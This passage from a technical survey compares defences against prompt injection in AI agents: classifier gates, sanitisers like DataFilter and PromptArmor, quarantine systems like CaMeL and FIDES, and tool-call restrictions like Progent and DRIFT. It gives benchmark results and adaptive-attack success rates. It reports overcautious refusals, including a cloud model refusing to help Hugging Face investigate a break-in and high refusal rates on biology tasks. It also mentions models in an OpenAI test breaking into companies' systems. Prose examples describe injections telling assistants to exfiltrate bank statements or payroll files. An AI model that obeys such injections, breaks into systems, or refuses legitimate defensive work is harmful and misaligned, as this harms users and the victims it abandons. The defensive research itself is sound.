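With no attacker present, the agent finished 32 of the 60 tasks without a filter, six with PIGuard and none with ProtectAI. Both filters had flagged instructions that the agent needed in order to continue. Their low attack success rates are therefore unimpressive, since an agent that can't get past the login page has little opportunity to send money to an attacker. PIGuard's low task completion scores are fairly credible, because three of the researchers had helped create it and had little reason to make it look bad.

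PromptGuard 2 did no visible damage when there was no attack. But when it detected an injection, the software discarded the entire tool result, including any facts the task required. Compared with no filter, the attack success rate fell by 10.6 percentage points and utility under attack fell by 34.7 points, so the agent failed more than three additional tasks for every attack the filter prevented.

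Leaving all the text in place preserves this information, but the model then has to ignore any injections itself. MetaSecAlign, which was trained to do this, finished 53.4% of the tasks under attack, and 9.0% of the attacks succeeded. But Nasr and colleagues' stronger attacks nearly always succeeded against the same model, so it can't adequately replace a gate where attackers are skilled.

AgentDyn probably overstates the loss for simpler jobs, because every task in it depends on a helpful outside instruction. An agent that summarises newsletters doesn't need to follow instructions in them. Li, Wen and colleagues also told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, since agents otherwise kept stopping. In a product with a user present, some of the failed tasks might have ended with a question instead. The main results come from older models, but the filters are separate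 programs and would discard the same text if used with a newer model.

### False alarms caused by single words

Filters flag harmless text partly because of its vocabulary. To measure this, *InjecGuard* (2024) introduced NotInject, a set of harmless prompts on which every flag is a false alarm. The researchers compared how often words appear in known injections and in ordinary requests, and picked those that rank much higher in the injections. They then removed words unrelated to attacks and had language models write harmless prompts around the rest.

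The prompts contain one, two or three trigger words, so a tester can see whether each extra word makes a classifier more likely to flag a prompt. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) ran several recent guard models on the set, with about 113 prompts for each number of trigger words.

| Guard model | One trigger word | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.88% | 0.88% | 2.65% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.00% | 0.88% | 3.54% |
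| LLaDA-Guard | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

A fourth model, Granite, was the most sensitive, flagging 2 prompts (1.77%) with one trigger word and 12 (10.62%) with three. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard flagged only two and four more prompts, respectively, which is weak evidence of a trend. All four did much better than the specialised injection classifiers described earlier, which flagged between 11.5% and 87.6% of a set of harmless prompts with such words. That may be because general guard models detect many kinds of harm and are less likely to react to the vocabulary of injections.

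Raising the threshold won't always fix these errors. WildGuard made only one mistake on the prompts with two trigger words, but it made it with 99.44% confidence. A threshold high enough to let that prompt through would also let through many attacks. LLaDA-Guard flagged no harmless prompts, but that result is only useful together with its miss rate, because a classifier that never flags anything would achieve the same.

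### Judging a fragment without its context

Some harmless inputs look dangerous without their context. "Send the six-digit code to continue" is normal on a bank's login page and suspicious in a customer review. Li, Wen and colleagues point out that instructions in an official part of a page are usually more reliable than those in a space where strangers can write. A gate that receives only the sentence lacks information about where it appeared, and a better classifier can't recover that information.

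Authorisation is harder to supply than location. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) describes what happened at Hugging Face, one of the companies whose systems were broken into in July by models taking an OpenAI test. Its staff asked their usual cloud model to help investigate, and the model refused. Switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with fewer restrictions, delayed their response. The refusal may have come from the model's training rather than a gate, but the loss is the same. Evidence of a break-in contains the same commands and code as the break-in, and nothing in it shows that the person asking is the victim.

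Bianco argues that such safeguards now hold back defenders more than attackers. He works for Talos, the security research group of Cisco, which sells security products. One incident can't establish his claim, but it does show that a false alarm at a bad time can do far more harm than the average one.

The software around a model can also change the refusal rate. On one of LatchBio's sets of biology tasks, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in an agent program called Pi and 16.8% of the time in Claude Code. Each program adds its own instructions and presents files differently, so the gate probably received different text. Opus 5 largely showed the reverse pattern, with more refusals in Claude Code on every set of tasks except those on biosecurity. A team therefore can't assume that a false-alarm rate measured in one program will hold in another.

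Outside the biosecurity tests, most of LatchBio's refusals came after the model had started work. In the median case it had already run four commands. LatchBio suspects that the raw data triggered the block, because 40% of these runs had opened a file in a format often used for data on gene activity in single cells. This gives the suspicion some support, but runs that finished normally may have opened such files just as often.

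One remedy is to give the gate more context. In AutoDojo's main test, DataFilter, which sees the user's request as well as the tool result, reduced the agent's completion of ordinary tasks far less than PIGuard did. But the gate should accept claims about purpose and authority only from a source that an attacker can't write to. If a line such as "this is an authorised security test" could get a web page past the gate, attackers would add it. The operator can give the gate the user's original request and verified role separately from the text under review.

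### How to measure the loss

To estimate how often a gate withholds harmless inputs, an operator should start with real traffic, because public tests contain a different mix of subjects. A simple random sample won't contain enough flagged inputs. If a gate flags 0.05% of requests, 10,000 random requests will include about five. It is better to sample the flagged inputs separately and have people who know the field judge whether they are harmless.

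Suppose a hospital's laboratory staff send 20,000 requests in a month and the gate flags 600. Reviewers check a random 200 of those and find that 180 were harmless. This suggests that about 540 of the 600 flags were false alarms, a false-alarm rate of roughly 2.7% for this group. The log also has to include tool results that the gate withheld from agents, since users can't report results they never see.

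The rate of wrongly blocked inputs, as measured from traffic, can fall even if the gate hasn't improved, because a biologist who is blocked every day may stop asking. The operator should therefore check whether any group has used the system less since the gate was introduced, and ask some of the people who left why they did.

A team needs to report results separately for each field and user group, with the number of inputs beside each rate. Zero flags in 15 questions is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, as the computer security result showed. To show with 95% confidence that a group's false-alarm rate is below 1%, the team needs about 300 harmless inputs from that group with no flags.

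To find out what is lost when the gate withholds flagged inputs, the team can replay recorded tasks with the gate on and off, using copies of the tools so that no email goes out twice. This invented example covers 400 of the hospital's tasks.

| User group | Tasks | Finished without the gate | Finished with gate and fallback | Finished with gate, fallbacks counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
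| Administrators | 300 | 270 | 269 | 267 |
| Laboratory staff | 60 | 54 | 48 | 30 |
| Security team | 40 | 34 | 27 | 16 |

With fallback, the gate prevents the hospital from finishing 14 of its 400 tasks. Of those 14, 13 belong to two groups that account for only a quarter of the work, and the security team loses about a fifth of what it could otherwise finish. The hospital could keep the gate for administrators and give the other two groups a different threshold or a verified exemption. Agents also fail at random, so the team should run the tasks without the gate at least twice to see how many results change by chance.

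The same replay should include planted attacks. Without them, the team could improve every number in the table by loosening the gate, and could not tell how many more attacks the gate then missed.

Users also need a way to appeal. Anthropic has a feedback button for wrongly blocked requests and says it uses the reports to narrow its safeguards. Its verification programmes and OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* also loosen restrictions for approved organisations. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers, but its programme is only for select institutions with service agreements with the company. A student or an independent researcher would have to rely on ordinary feedback.

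An operator should send appeals to a reviewer who has the context the gate lacked, including the user's role and the earlier conversation. The reviewer can add confirmed mistakes to the test set, so the team notices if a later version repeats them. The number of appeals is a poor measure of the number of mistakes, because most people will reword the question or give up instead of appealing.

Even a fast appeal may be too slow during a break-in. Bianco advises security teams to track how often their models refuse and to have another model ready. A team can do much of this in advance by running the requests from its last few investigations through the gate and noting which ones fail.

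## Removing or quarantining instructions in untrusted text

Two designs are meant to keep the useful part of a web page that contains a hostile instruction. Sanitisation removes the instruction before the agent's model reads the rest of the page. Quarantine gives the page to a second model that has no tools, so the model that controls the tools never reads any of it.

### Rewriting a text with DataFilter

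Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, describe a sanitiser built from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model. It works in four steps:

1. The software gives the filter the user's instruction and the untrusted data, with a special marker between them.
2. The filter writes the data out again, leaving out any commands, requests or questions that don't serve the user's instruction.
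3. It finishes with an end marker, because early versions sometimes repeated the text endlessly.
4. The main model receives the user's instruction and the cleaned data, but not the original.

If a tool returns structured data, the software separates the fields, has the filter clean each one and puts them back together, because filtering all the data at once could break the format.

The filter needs the user's instruction so that it can distinguish an injection from commands that should stay, such as the items on a to-do list. An early version that received only the data stopped every attack in AgentDojo, but did so by removing every sentence that looked like an instruction.

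To train the filter, Wang, Chen and colleagues took about 19,000 harmless examples from Alpaca, a public dataset, each with an instruction u and some accompanying text. They simulated attacks by inserting the instruction and text from one example into the text of another, at the start, at the end or somewhere in between. Training then minimised

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log p_{\theta}(x_{\text{clean}} \mid u, x)$$

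where x is the text with the injection, x_clean is the same text without it, and θ stands for the filter's parameters. The loss is low when the filter gives the correct text a high probability, so it has to delete the injection and copy everything else exactly. The training set also included every example without an injection, to teach the filter to leave harmless text alone. In some examples the harmless text broke off early. Early versions of the filter had tended to delete an injection and then invent an ending for the text that remained.

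The table gives the highest success rate of any fixed attack in each test. InjecAgent uses a single tool result per case, and the separation test is the one by Zverev and colleagues described earlier.

| Test | Model | No defence | DataFilter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| InjecAgent | GPT-4o | 38.6% | 2.0% |
| Separation test | GPT-4o | 35.9% | 3.4% |
| Separation test | Llama-3.1-8B | 95.0% | 4.6% |

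With no attack present, the GPT-4o agent finished 79.4% of AgentDojo's 97 tasks with the filter and 81.4% without it, a difference of two tasks. Under the strongest fixed attacks, the filter raised the agent's utility from about 46% to 72%. For an agent running on GPT-5.1, the filter added an estimated 0.6 seconds and a twentieth of a cent per task.

Attackers who adapt do much better. They succeeded a third of the time in Ma and colleagues' test, and 83% of the time with the strongest attack that Wang, Chen and colleagues tried. The successful injections were often written to look like a necessary step in the user's task, which makes them hard to detect for a filter designed to keep whatever serves that task.

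DataFilter also did less well on newer models. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) tested it with documents that contained one of three attacks an AI agent had discovered. With DataFilter, at least one of the three succeeded in 32.1% of cases on GPT-5.4 mini, 12.5% on GPT-5.4 and 17.9% on Kimi-K2.6, compared with 71.4% to 87.5% without a defence. DataFilter lowered the models' scores on questions about the documents by 9 to 12 percentage points, compared with the two-point loss on AgentDojo.

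A model that rewrites a long invoice to remove instructions could change a digit in an account number, a risk that blocking the invoice avoids. An operator can guard against this with a short program that checks whether the cleaned text differs from the original only in missing passages.

### Deleting only the suspect passage

*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that shares its name with the security firm behind FrontierBreach. The method prompts an ordinary language model to check a text for injections and quote any it finds. Software then finds the quoted words in the original text and deletes them, allowing for small differences in spacing and punctuation. Deleting passages from the original mostly avoids copying errors, and the method needs no training.

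Shi and colleagues tested several guard models on AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 running the agent. They used four fixed attacks and counted an attacker's goal as achieved if any of the four worked.

| Guard model | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Attack success rate | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 54.53% | 64.27% |
| GPT-3.5 | 15.74% | 11.24% | 6.84% | 51.35% |
| GPT-4o | 0.23% | 0.07% | 0.47% | 68.68% |
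| GPT-4.1 | 0.13% | 0.56% | 0.00% | 72.02% |
| o4-mini | 0.47% | 0.34% | 0.08% | 76.35% |

More than half of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 when it ran the agent, but it missed almost none when its only task was to detect them. Kariyappa and Suh's separate monitor for conflicting instructions relies on the same difference. The guard has to be reasonably capable, however. GPT-3.5 didn't recognize the term "prompt injection" and missed 60.24% of injections. Shi and colleagues reduced the misses by adding a definition to the prompt, but this also raised the false-alarm rate from 0.06% to 11.24%. A much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, flagged 62.57% of harmless texts when it answered directly and missed 75.71% of attacks when it reasoned first.

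Shi and colleagues also tried an automated attack that adapted to PromptArmor, and it succeeded only 0.34% of the time. Wang, Chen and colleagues used a stronger attack, which succeeded 93% of the time against their own reconstruction of PromptArmor. A developer's adaptive test can therefore be far too easy, even when done in good faith.

*CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) aims to remove only instructions addressed to an AI system. A small classifier is trained to flag the tokens in those instructions, and the software deletes them. In one training example, a letter tells a man called John to post his application and make a payment, and a note further down tells his email assistant to send out his bank statements. The classifier should flag the note but not the requests to John.

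This rule makes training data easy to get. Das and colleagues trained their filter on 4,000 ordinary examples labelled by GPT-4, with no attacks. They chose a type of model that can't follow instructions, so that it would be harder for an injection to take over the filter. But under this rule, a fraudulent payment request addressed to John would stay in the letter, and an agent that pays his bills might act on it.

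Das and colleagues later added simulated attacks to the training data. This second version of the filter reduced the success rate of a fixed attack on AgentDojo from 34.67% to 3.48% for GPT-4o, from 4.95% to 0.74% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 16.02% to 0.84% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They found no significant loss of utility. With no attack present, GPT-4o finished eight more tasks with the filter, while Gemini finished five fewer, compared with 11 fewer with the first version. In a separate test, the cleaned text exactly matched the text before the injection 82% of the time. In the rest, the filter left something behind or removed something harmless.

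The filter did worse on questions about computer code, where the first version lowered attack success only from 35.5% to 35.0%. It deleted the instructions but left the malicious code beside them. *PARSE* (2026) hypothesizes that the filter could also delete harmless legal or financial wording, such as "shall".

Before training the second version of their filter, Das and colleagues invited experts to attack an email agent protected by the first. The experts had the source code but not the classifier's weights, and they could see which passages the filter removed. Their attacks succeeded in 34.37% of attempts without the filter and 2.82% with it. The second version stopped one of their two successful strategies and lowered the rate to 1.69%. Das and colleagues acknowledge that the filter is still vulnerable to the other strategy, which presented the attacker's aim as something other than an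 instruction to an AI.

### Firewalls on both sides of a tool

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, place two filters, which they call firewalls, between an agent and its tools. The Minimizer checks what the agent is about to send to a tool and removes private details that the user's task doesn't require. If an agent is booking a table, for example, the Minimizer might delete the user's passport number from the request. The Sanitizer rewrites what the tool returns to remove any injections, and is the only one of the two that withholds anything from the model.

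The Sanitizer is an ordinary language model with a short prompt, which *No More, No Less* (2026) reproduces. The prompt contains the user's task, the tool's output, and instructions to remove any injection unrelated to the task, keep the format and leave personal information in place. The model must return a brief explanation with the cleaned text.

These are the results for a GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo.

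| Defence | Clean utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Minimizer | 70.0% | 50.0% | 18.2% |
| Sanitizer | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| Both | 58.4% | 58.6% | 0.0% |

The Minimizer helped mainly against data theft, and it often removed details the task needed. Adding it to the Sanitizer stopped no further attacks in this test and lowered clean utility by another 16 points. On τ-bench, a set of customer-service conversations, the Sanitizer alone cut attack success from 56.1% to zero, and the agent finished more tasks than before. Attack success fell from 8.3% to 0.3% on InjecAgent and from 68.8% to 16.3% on Agent Security Bench.

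Bhagwatkar and colleagues report that the Sanitizer missed 0.47% of attacks and raised no false alarms. The zero false-alarm rate is doubtful, because clean utility fell by nine points. Nine tasks suffered in at least two of three runs. The researchers attribute seven of these failures to the agent's own mistakes, but in the other two the Sanitizer had deleted something the task required.

Their main conclusion is that the tests are too easy and sometimes broken, so they don't treat their success as proof that firewalls are enough. In AgentDojo, some injections overwrite information the agent needs, such as the amounts on a bill, so the agent can't finish the task even if it ignores the attack. Some tasks also count as failures when the agent sends the right message plus an extra one. Correcting these faults raised an undefended agent's utility under attack from 60.9% to 72.2%. Results from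 the original version therefore probably understate how much work an agent can finish under attack.

Agent Security Bench had a more serious fault. It forced the attacker's tools into the agent's selection, then counted any use of them as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose its own tools, attack success fell from 73.6% to 9.3% without any defence. An agent could also get a perfect utility score by calling every available tool. InjecAgent doesn't measure utility, so a filter that deleted everything would get an excellent score. Bhagwatkar and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using these two benchmarks to evaluate security.

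Bhagwatkar and colleagues' Sanitizer stopped every attack in AgentDojo's standard test. They then attacked it themselves in AgentDojo's workplace-chat tasks. They started with an existing attack, tried more deceptive templates where it failed, and finally used a language model that knew about the defence to rewrite, over ten rounds, the attacks that still failed. Of these attacks, 30.0% succeeded against the Sanitizer and 75.5% against PromptArmor. Bhagwatkar and colleagues think the Sanitizer did better because it rewrites the whole text without the injection, whereas PromptArmor has to identify the exact passage to delete.

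### Marking text instead of removing it

Spotlighting leaves the untrusted text in the context but marks it, for example by putting special symbols around it or encoding it. The developer then tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked text. The method adds almost no overhead and can't delete anything useful. But the model still processes the attack, so the defence depends on how reliably it follows the developer's instruction.

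Das and colleagues cite an early study in which spotlighting cut attack success from over 50% to under 2%. Later tests found much smaller effects. In Wang, Chen and colleagues' test on AgentDojo, spotlighting lowered the success rate of the most successful attack from 42.5% to 30.9%, while DataFilter lowered it to 0.0%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that spotlighting reduced attack success from 57.7% to 41.7%. Spotlighting failed 99% of the time against the strongest adaptive attack.

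Zhang and colleagues developed Pictionary, a more unusual way of marking text that converts all untrusted text into images before the model reads it. Models learn to follow instructions mostly from text, so they are less likely to follow instructions in an image, even though they can read them. Zhang and colleagues pooled every attack that human experts and automated methods had found, and counted a case as broken if any of them succeeded. With Pictionary, the share of broken cases on AgentDojo's banking tasks fell from 97.6% to 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 83.3% to 31.0% for GPT-5.4 mini, but only from 100% to 97.8% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

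The pictures made little difference to customer-service tasks, but they lowered two of three models' success rates by 9 to 10 percentage points on software repairs, where one misread character can ruin the result. After Zhang and colleagues trained three models on harmless instructions in images, attacks in images succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often, so developers who train models to operate screens may unintentionally weaken this defence.

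### Keeping the planner away from the text

Every method so far relies on a model to recognise or resist an injection. Quarantine is meant to make recognition unnecessary. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a two-model pattern that Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model, or planner, receives only trusted instructions and decides which tools to use. A quarantined model, or reader, processes the untrusted text but can't call any tools.

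CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, implements this pattern. The planner writes a short program from the user's request and the tool descriptions. A separate interpreter runs the program and stores each result in a variable, which the planner can refer to by name but never reads. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that the interpreter also labels each value with its source and who may read it. Before every tool call, the developer's policy checks these labels and allows or refuses the call.

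Suppose a user asks an agent to send the budget report to the address named in Monday's meeting notes. An outside contractor who can edit the notes has added a line telling AI assistants to send out the payroll file too. In simplified form, the planner's program might be:

```
notes   = read_file("monday-notes")
address = ask_reader("Where should the report go?", notes, EmailAddress)
report  = read_file("budget-report")
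send_email(address, report)
```

| Step | What the planner has | What the reader has | What the interpreter does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the program | The request and the tool descriptions | Nothing | Waits |
| Open the notes | The name "notes" | Nothing | Stores the notes and labels them |
| Find the address | The name "address" | The notes, including the hostile line | Accepts only an answer in the form of an email address |
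| Open the report | The name "report" | Nothing | Stores the report and labels it |
| Send the email | The names "address" and "report" | Nothing | Checks the policy, then sends the email or refuses |

The planner never sees the notes, the hostile line, the address or the report. It finished writing the program before the notes were opened, and the program has no step that opens the payroll file. Even if the hostile line fools the reader completely, the reader can only return an email address.

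But it can return the wrong address. If the contractor changes the address in the notes, the program runs as planned and sends the report to the contractor, unless the policy prevents it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how CaMeL's policy checks can stop an attacker who alters a recipient or a file name. Here, the developer could allow the report to go only to people who already have permission to read it.

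A stricter policy might block email to any address that came from untrusted text. This would stop the contractor, but also the user's task, since the correct address comes from the same notes. The developer could instead have the software look up the address in the company directory or ask the user to confirm it.

### Hiding only untrusted results

CaMeL's planner has to write the whole program in advance. Microsoft's FIDES lets the planner work step by step and hides a tool result only when its label makes that necessary. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data two labels, one for whether its source is trusted and one for who may read it. When the system combines two pieces of data, a and b, the result counts as trusted only if both were, and its permitted readers are the people who could read both:

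$$R(a,b) = R(a) \cap R(b)$$

If Ana and Ben may read one file and Ben and Carla another, only Ben may read a summary of the two.

FIDES also labels the planner's context. A result from a trusted company database can go straight into that context. A stranger's email would make the whole context untrusted, so FIDES stores the email in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.

In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user wants to send their manager a summary of recent emails about a project. FIDES can have a quarantined model write the summary, then send it without the planner reading the emails. If the planner needs information from the emails, it can query the quarantined model and restrict the form of the answer, such as to yes or no. An attacker might change a "no" to a "yes", but couldn't get instructions into the planner's context.

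The planner in FIDES can also open the variable and read the emails. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) points out that CaMeL's plan can't depend on tool results in this way, and that FIDES allows this flexibility by restricting what the agent may do afterwards. Once untrusted text is in its context, the agent might be allowed to draft a reply but not to email anyone outside the company.

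*Flowsh* (2026) sets out two policies for such systems. The integrity policy allows an action only if the decision to take it is based entirely on trusted sources. The confidentiality policy restricts who may read the data. If a developer requires each action to satisfy at least one of the two policies, a user can send a private file to a new client, but a hostile email cannot make the system send it.

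FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo when it enforced suitable policies, but every planner that Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES, was vulnerable to practical attacks when the policy checks were turned off. Hiding text from the planner therefore wasn't enough in their system, and the guarantee depended on someone writing suitable policies.

### What the guarantee covers

Peters-Gill and colleagues call CaMeL's central guarantee control-flow integrity. Everything the agent does must follow a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. However an attacker words an injection, it can't add a step to the plan, because the planner never reads it. None of the filters above offers a comparable guarantee.

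However, the attacker can still influence which of the planned steps the agent takes. If the program pays invoices that the reader marks as correct and asks the user about the rest, an attacker can write an invoice that steers the agent towards paying. The attacker can also change the content passed between steps. In the invoice scam described earlier, quarantine would keep the hidden text from the planner, but the reader could still put the fake urgent item in the summary and the employee could still believe it.

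A policy can close some of these gaps. Nikolaou and colleagues express one for payments in temporal logic, a notation for statements about every path a program might take:

$$\mathbf{AG}\,(\text{call\_send\_money} \Rightarrow \neg(\text{recipient\_tainted} \lor \text{amount\_tainted}))$$

Whenever the program sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount may come from an untrusted source. This rule would have stopped the agent from paying the tampered bill in Ma and colleagues' test. It would also stop the agent from paying any genuine bill whose details appear only in the bill itself.

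CaMeL checks its policies only when the program reaches a tool call, so a long job can fail at its last step after the earlier ones have taken effect. CaMeLoT, an addition by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole program before it runs and sends the planner an explanation if the program breaks a rule. It may reject some safe programs because it simplifies loops. An operator also has to trust the interpreter. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that some features of Python make strong guarantees difficult, and recommends a simpler language designed for security.

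The guarantee can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and told it to send a coworker a summary of job applicants' details. The first agent read a database that contained an injection. The second, a coordinator, had the data summarised and sent the summary to the third. Neither of their planners read the injection. But the third agent treated the coordinator's message as a request from its user, so its planner read the injection and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

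They prove that this weakness is general. If a system has at least two agents and a tool that returns untrusted text, and the agents can use tool results in later calls, some request will lead an agent to plan from untrusted text. They address this by splitting each message between agents into an instruction, which the next planner may read, and a set of variables, which it may not. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains material from a tool. An agent's memory could probably create the same problem if the software saved a value without its label and later presented it as trusted.

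Peters-Gill and colleagues tested 949 fixed attacks per model. On average, 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% succeeded when each agent was protected separately, and none succeeded with the split messages. They used no policies, so the results don't measure protection against altered addresses or amounts in a plan that otherwise runs correctly.

### Tasks whose steps depend on the text

Some tasks don't fit into a program written in advance. Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if a single sequence of tool calls and a single answer would work whatever the data turned out to be. If S(d) is the set of sequences that solve the task when the data are d, this means

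$$\bigcap_{d} S(d) \neq \varnothing$$

By this definition, even the meeting-notes task depends on the data, because a different address requires a different call. The reader solves that problem because only one value changes, and a variable can stand in for it. A request to "complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" is much harder because the steps are in the app, and the planner can't write a program for tasks it hasn't read. It could write branches for the kinds of task it expects, but then the text would determine which branch runs.

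In Ma and colleagues' tests, filters failed most often on requests that don't specify the action to take. Quarantine fails by leaving tasks unfinished. Ma and colleagues cite results in which CaMeL finished no tasks with any model on AgentDyn, whose tasks all depend on outside instructions. CaMeL also let no attacks through, but an agent that took no action would get the same result. Ma and colleagues didn't run CaMeL on AgentDyn themselves because it would have needed extensive policies for each group of tasks.

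The planner also has to know what a tool's results will look like, because it writes the code that processes them before the tool runs. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add this information to every tool description. That is a modest job for a company's own tools, but web pages have no fixed format, so the agent has to leave more of the work to the reader model.

### The cost in unfinished tasks

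On tasks that quarantine can handle, it lowers performance less for stronger models. In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues reported results for five models on 112 professional tasks, each divided by a coordinator among four specialised agents. Protecting each agent with CaMeL reduced the share of finished tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Splitting the messages between agents reduced it by another 3.2 points on average and 0.85 points for those two. Older models often lost much more. In the results that Bhagwatkar and colleagues cite, a GPT-4o agent with CaMeL finished 53.6% of AgentDojo's tasks, while their own undefended agent finished 83.0%. They also found that CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens as an undefended agent.

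FIDES loses less utility, at least on AgentDojo. With the policy checks off, hiding and revealing text lowered utility by 6.3% compared with a basic planner. With the checks on, FIDES finished 8% more tasks than the basic planner on GPT-4o and 16% more on OpenAI's o1, because the basic planner's context became untrusted sooner and the policies then blocked more of its actions. Costa and colleagues published these figures in 2025, and both models are now old.

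The strongest models also have less to gain from quarantine in tests with fixed attacks. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' test, attacks without CaMeL in place succeeded 1.5% of the time against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that the attacks may have been too weak to show GPT-5.5's vulnerabilities. The 10.0% attack success rate against Fable 5.2 on the harder FrontierBreach test supports that warning.

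The expected-loss rule from earlier can help with the choice. If quarantine stops every attack but prevents the agent from finishing a share Δ of its tasks, each worth V, it pays for itself when

$$p\,a\,L > \Delta V$$

In the invented mail example, one email in 1,000 is malicious and a successful attack costs $10,000 (L). With a model that fails 10% of the time and a Δ of 13.4%, quarantine is worthwhile if a finished task is worth less than about $7.50. With a model that fails 0.3% of the time, that limit falls to about 22 cents. L is much higher for an agent that can move large sums, and both limits rise in proportion.

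An operator can make a different choice for each task. Paying a known supplier follows a fixed series of steps and could cause a large loss, so it suits quarantine with a strict policy. Working through a to-do list needs a model that can read the list, so it is probably better to use a sanitiser and require confirmation before any irreversible action.

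## Restricting an agent's tools instead of its inputs

Asking a user to confirm a payment restricts what an agent can do without limiting what it can read. Developers can build a whole defence this way, letting the agent read every email and web page in full while separate software checks each tool call before it runs.

An agent can send money or delete a file only by calling a tool, and a tool call has a fixed form, consisting of the tool's name and a few values such as a recipient and an amount. Ordinary software can check those values exactly, whereas a gate on inputs has to classify free text that an attacker can keep rewording. Restricting tools also doesn't remove any input the task might need. However, it is hard to decide which calls a task requires, because the answer is often in text the agent hasn't read yet.

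### Choosing the tools in advance

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced both the test of that name and an early version of this approach, called a tool filter. The model chooses the tools it needs before it reads any untrusted text, and the software then removes the others. If the user wants a summary of their mail, the agent keeps the tool that reads email and loses the one that sends it, so a stranger's email can't make it forward anything.

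With GPT-4o, the filter lowered the attack success rate to 7.5%. It worked mainly because many tasks only required reading data, while the attacks required sending or changing something. In 17% of the test cases, however, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough to carry out the attack. The filter also fails when the agent can't know in advance which tools it will need.

That happens constantly in AgentDyn, whose tasks depend on instructions the agent finds along the way. Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, ran the filter on AgentDyn's 60 tasks. GPT-4o finished 32 tasks without a defence and five with the filter, while Gemini-2.5-Flash finished 22 and none. The attack success rate for GPT-4o fell from 37.4% to 3.6%, probably in part because the agent did so little.

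For simpler jobs, the filter can also save money. In *DRIFT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that a GPT-4o-mini agent used about 40% fewer tokens on AgentDojo with the filter, because the model no longer had to read the descriptions of dozens of tools. An agent that only summarises newsletters should have only the tools it needs for that job.

### Rules for each call

The tool filter either removes a tool or leaves it fully available, so an agent that may send email can send it to anyone. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system whose rules also cover the values passed in a tool call. A rule might let the agent read only the 20 most recent emails, or send Slack messages to only one person. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows and tells the agent why, so it can continue the task another way.

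A language model writes the first rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything untrusted. It can then propose changes as the agent learns more. In one example, a user asks the agent to do whatever Alice's weekly to-do email says:

1. The first rules allow only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of the user's recent mail, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes rules that allow reading mail and posting to Slack. These add permissions, so they need approval.
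3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model proposes allowing messages to that name only. This removes permissions, so it takes effect automatically.
4. One of the recent emails contains an injection telling the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows sending email, so Progent blocks the call. If the injection also fools the model that writes the rules, its proposal to allow email needs approval.

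If A(P) is the set of calls that the current rules P allow, new rules P′ take effect automatically only when

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, checks this without a language model, so an injection can't add a permission unless someone approves it.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent lowered the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. But the researchers set it to approve every added permission automatically, which removes the guarantee, so the 1.0% depends on how well the model writes rules. The rate was 2.5% when the first rules stayed fixed for the whole task, and zero when a person reviewed the first rules and every added permission. Only 6% of the proposed changes added permissions, so the reviewer would have little to read but might still approve requests too readily. Li, Cao and Xiao point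 out in *ToolFence* (2026) that users accept the vast majority of permission requests.

Progent did much worse in the AgentDyn test by Ma, Xiao and colleagues. Across four models, the agent finished between 1.7% and 10.0% of the tasks, and up to 17.1% of the attacks succeeded.

### A plan with checks

Before the agent reads any outside text, DRIFT has a model list the shortest sequence of tool calls that would complete the request and the values each call should contain. If the user wants a flight from Paris to London, a booking from London to New York fails the check against this plan, even though it uses the expected tool.

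Holding the agent to a fixed plan stopped most attacks in AgentDojo, but the agent also completed fewer tasks. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rate fell from 30.7% to 2.1%, and clean utility, the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, fell from 63.6% to 43.2%. The drop was largest for tasks that needed three or more tool calls. Li, Liu and colleagues therefore let the agent depart from the plan in their system, DRIFT. It approves any extra call that only reads something. If a call would change data or contact someone, a model judges whether the call serves the user's request. If the model decides it doesn't, DRIFT asks the user for approval. In the tests, asking the user counted as a refusal. With these exceptions, clean utility recovered to 58.5% and the attack success rate rose to 5.4%.

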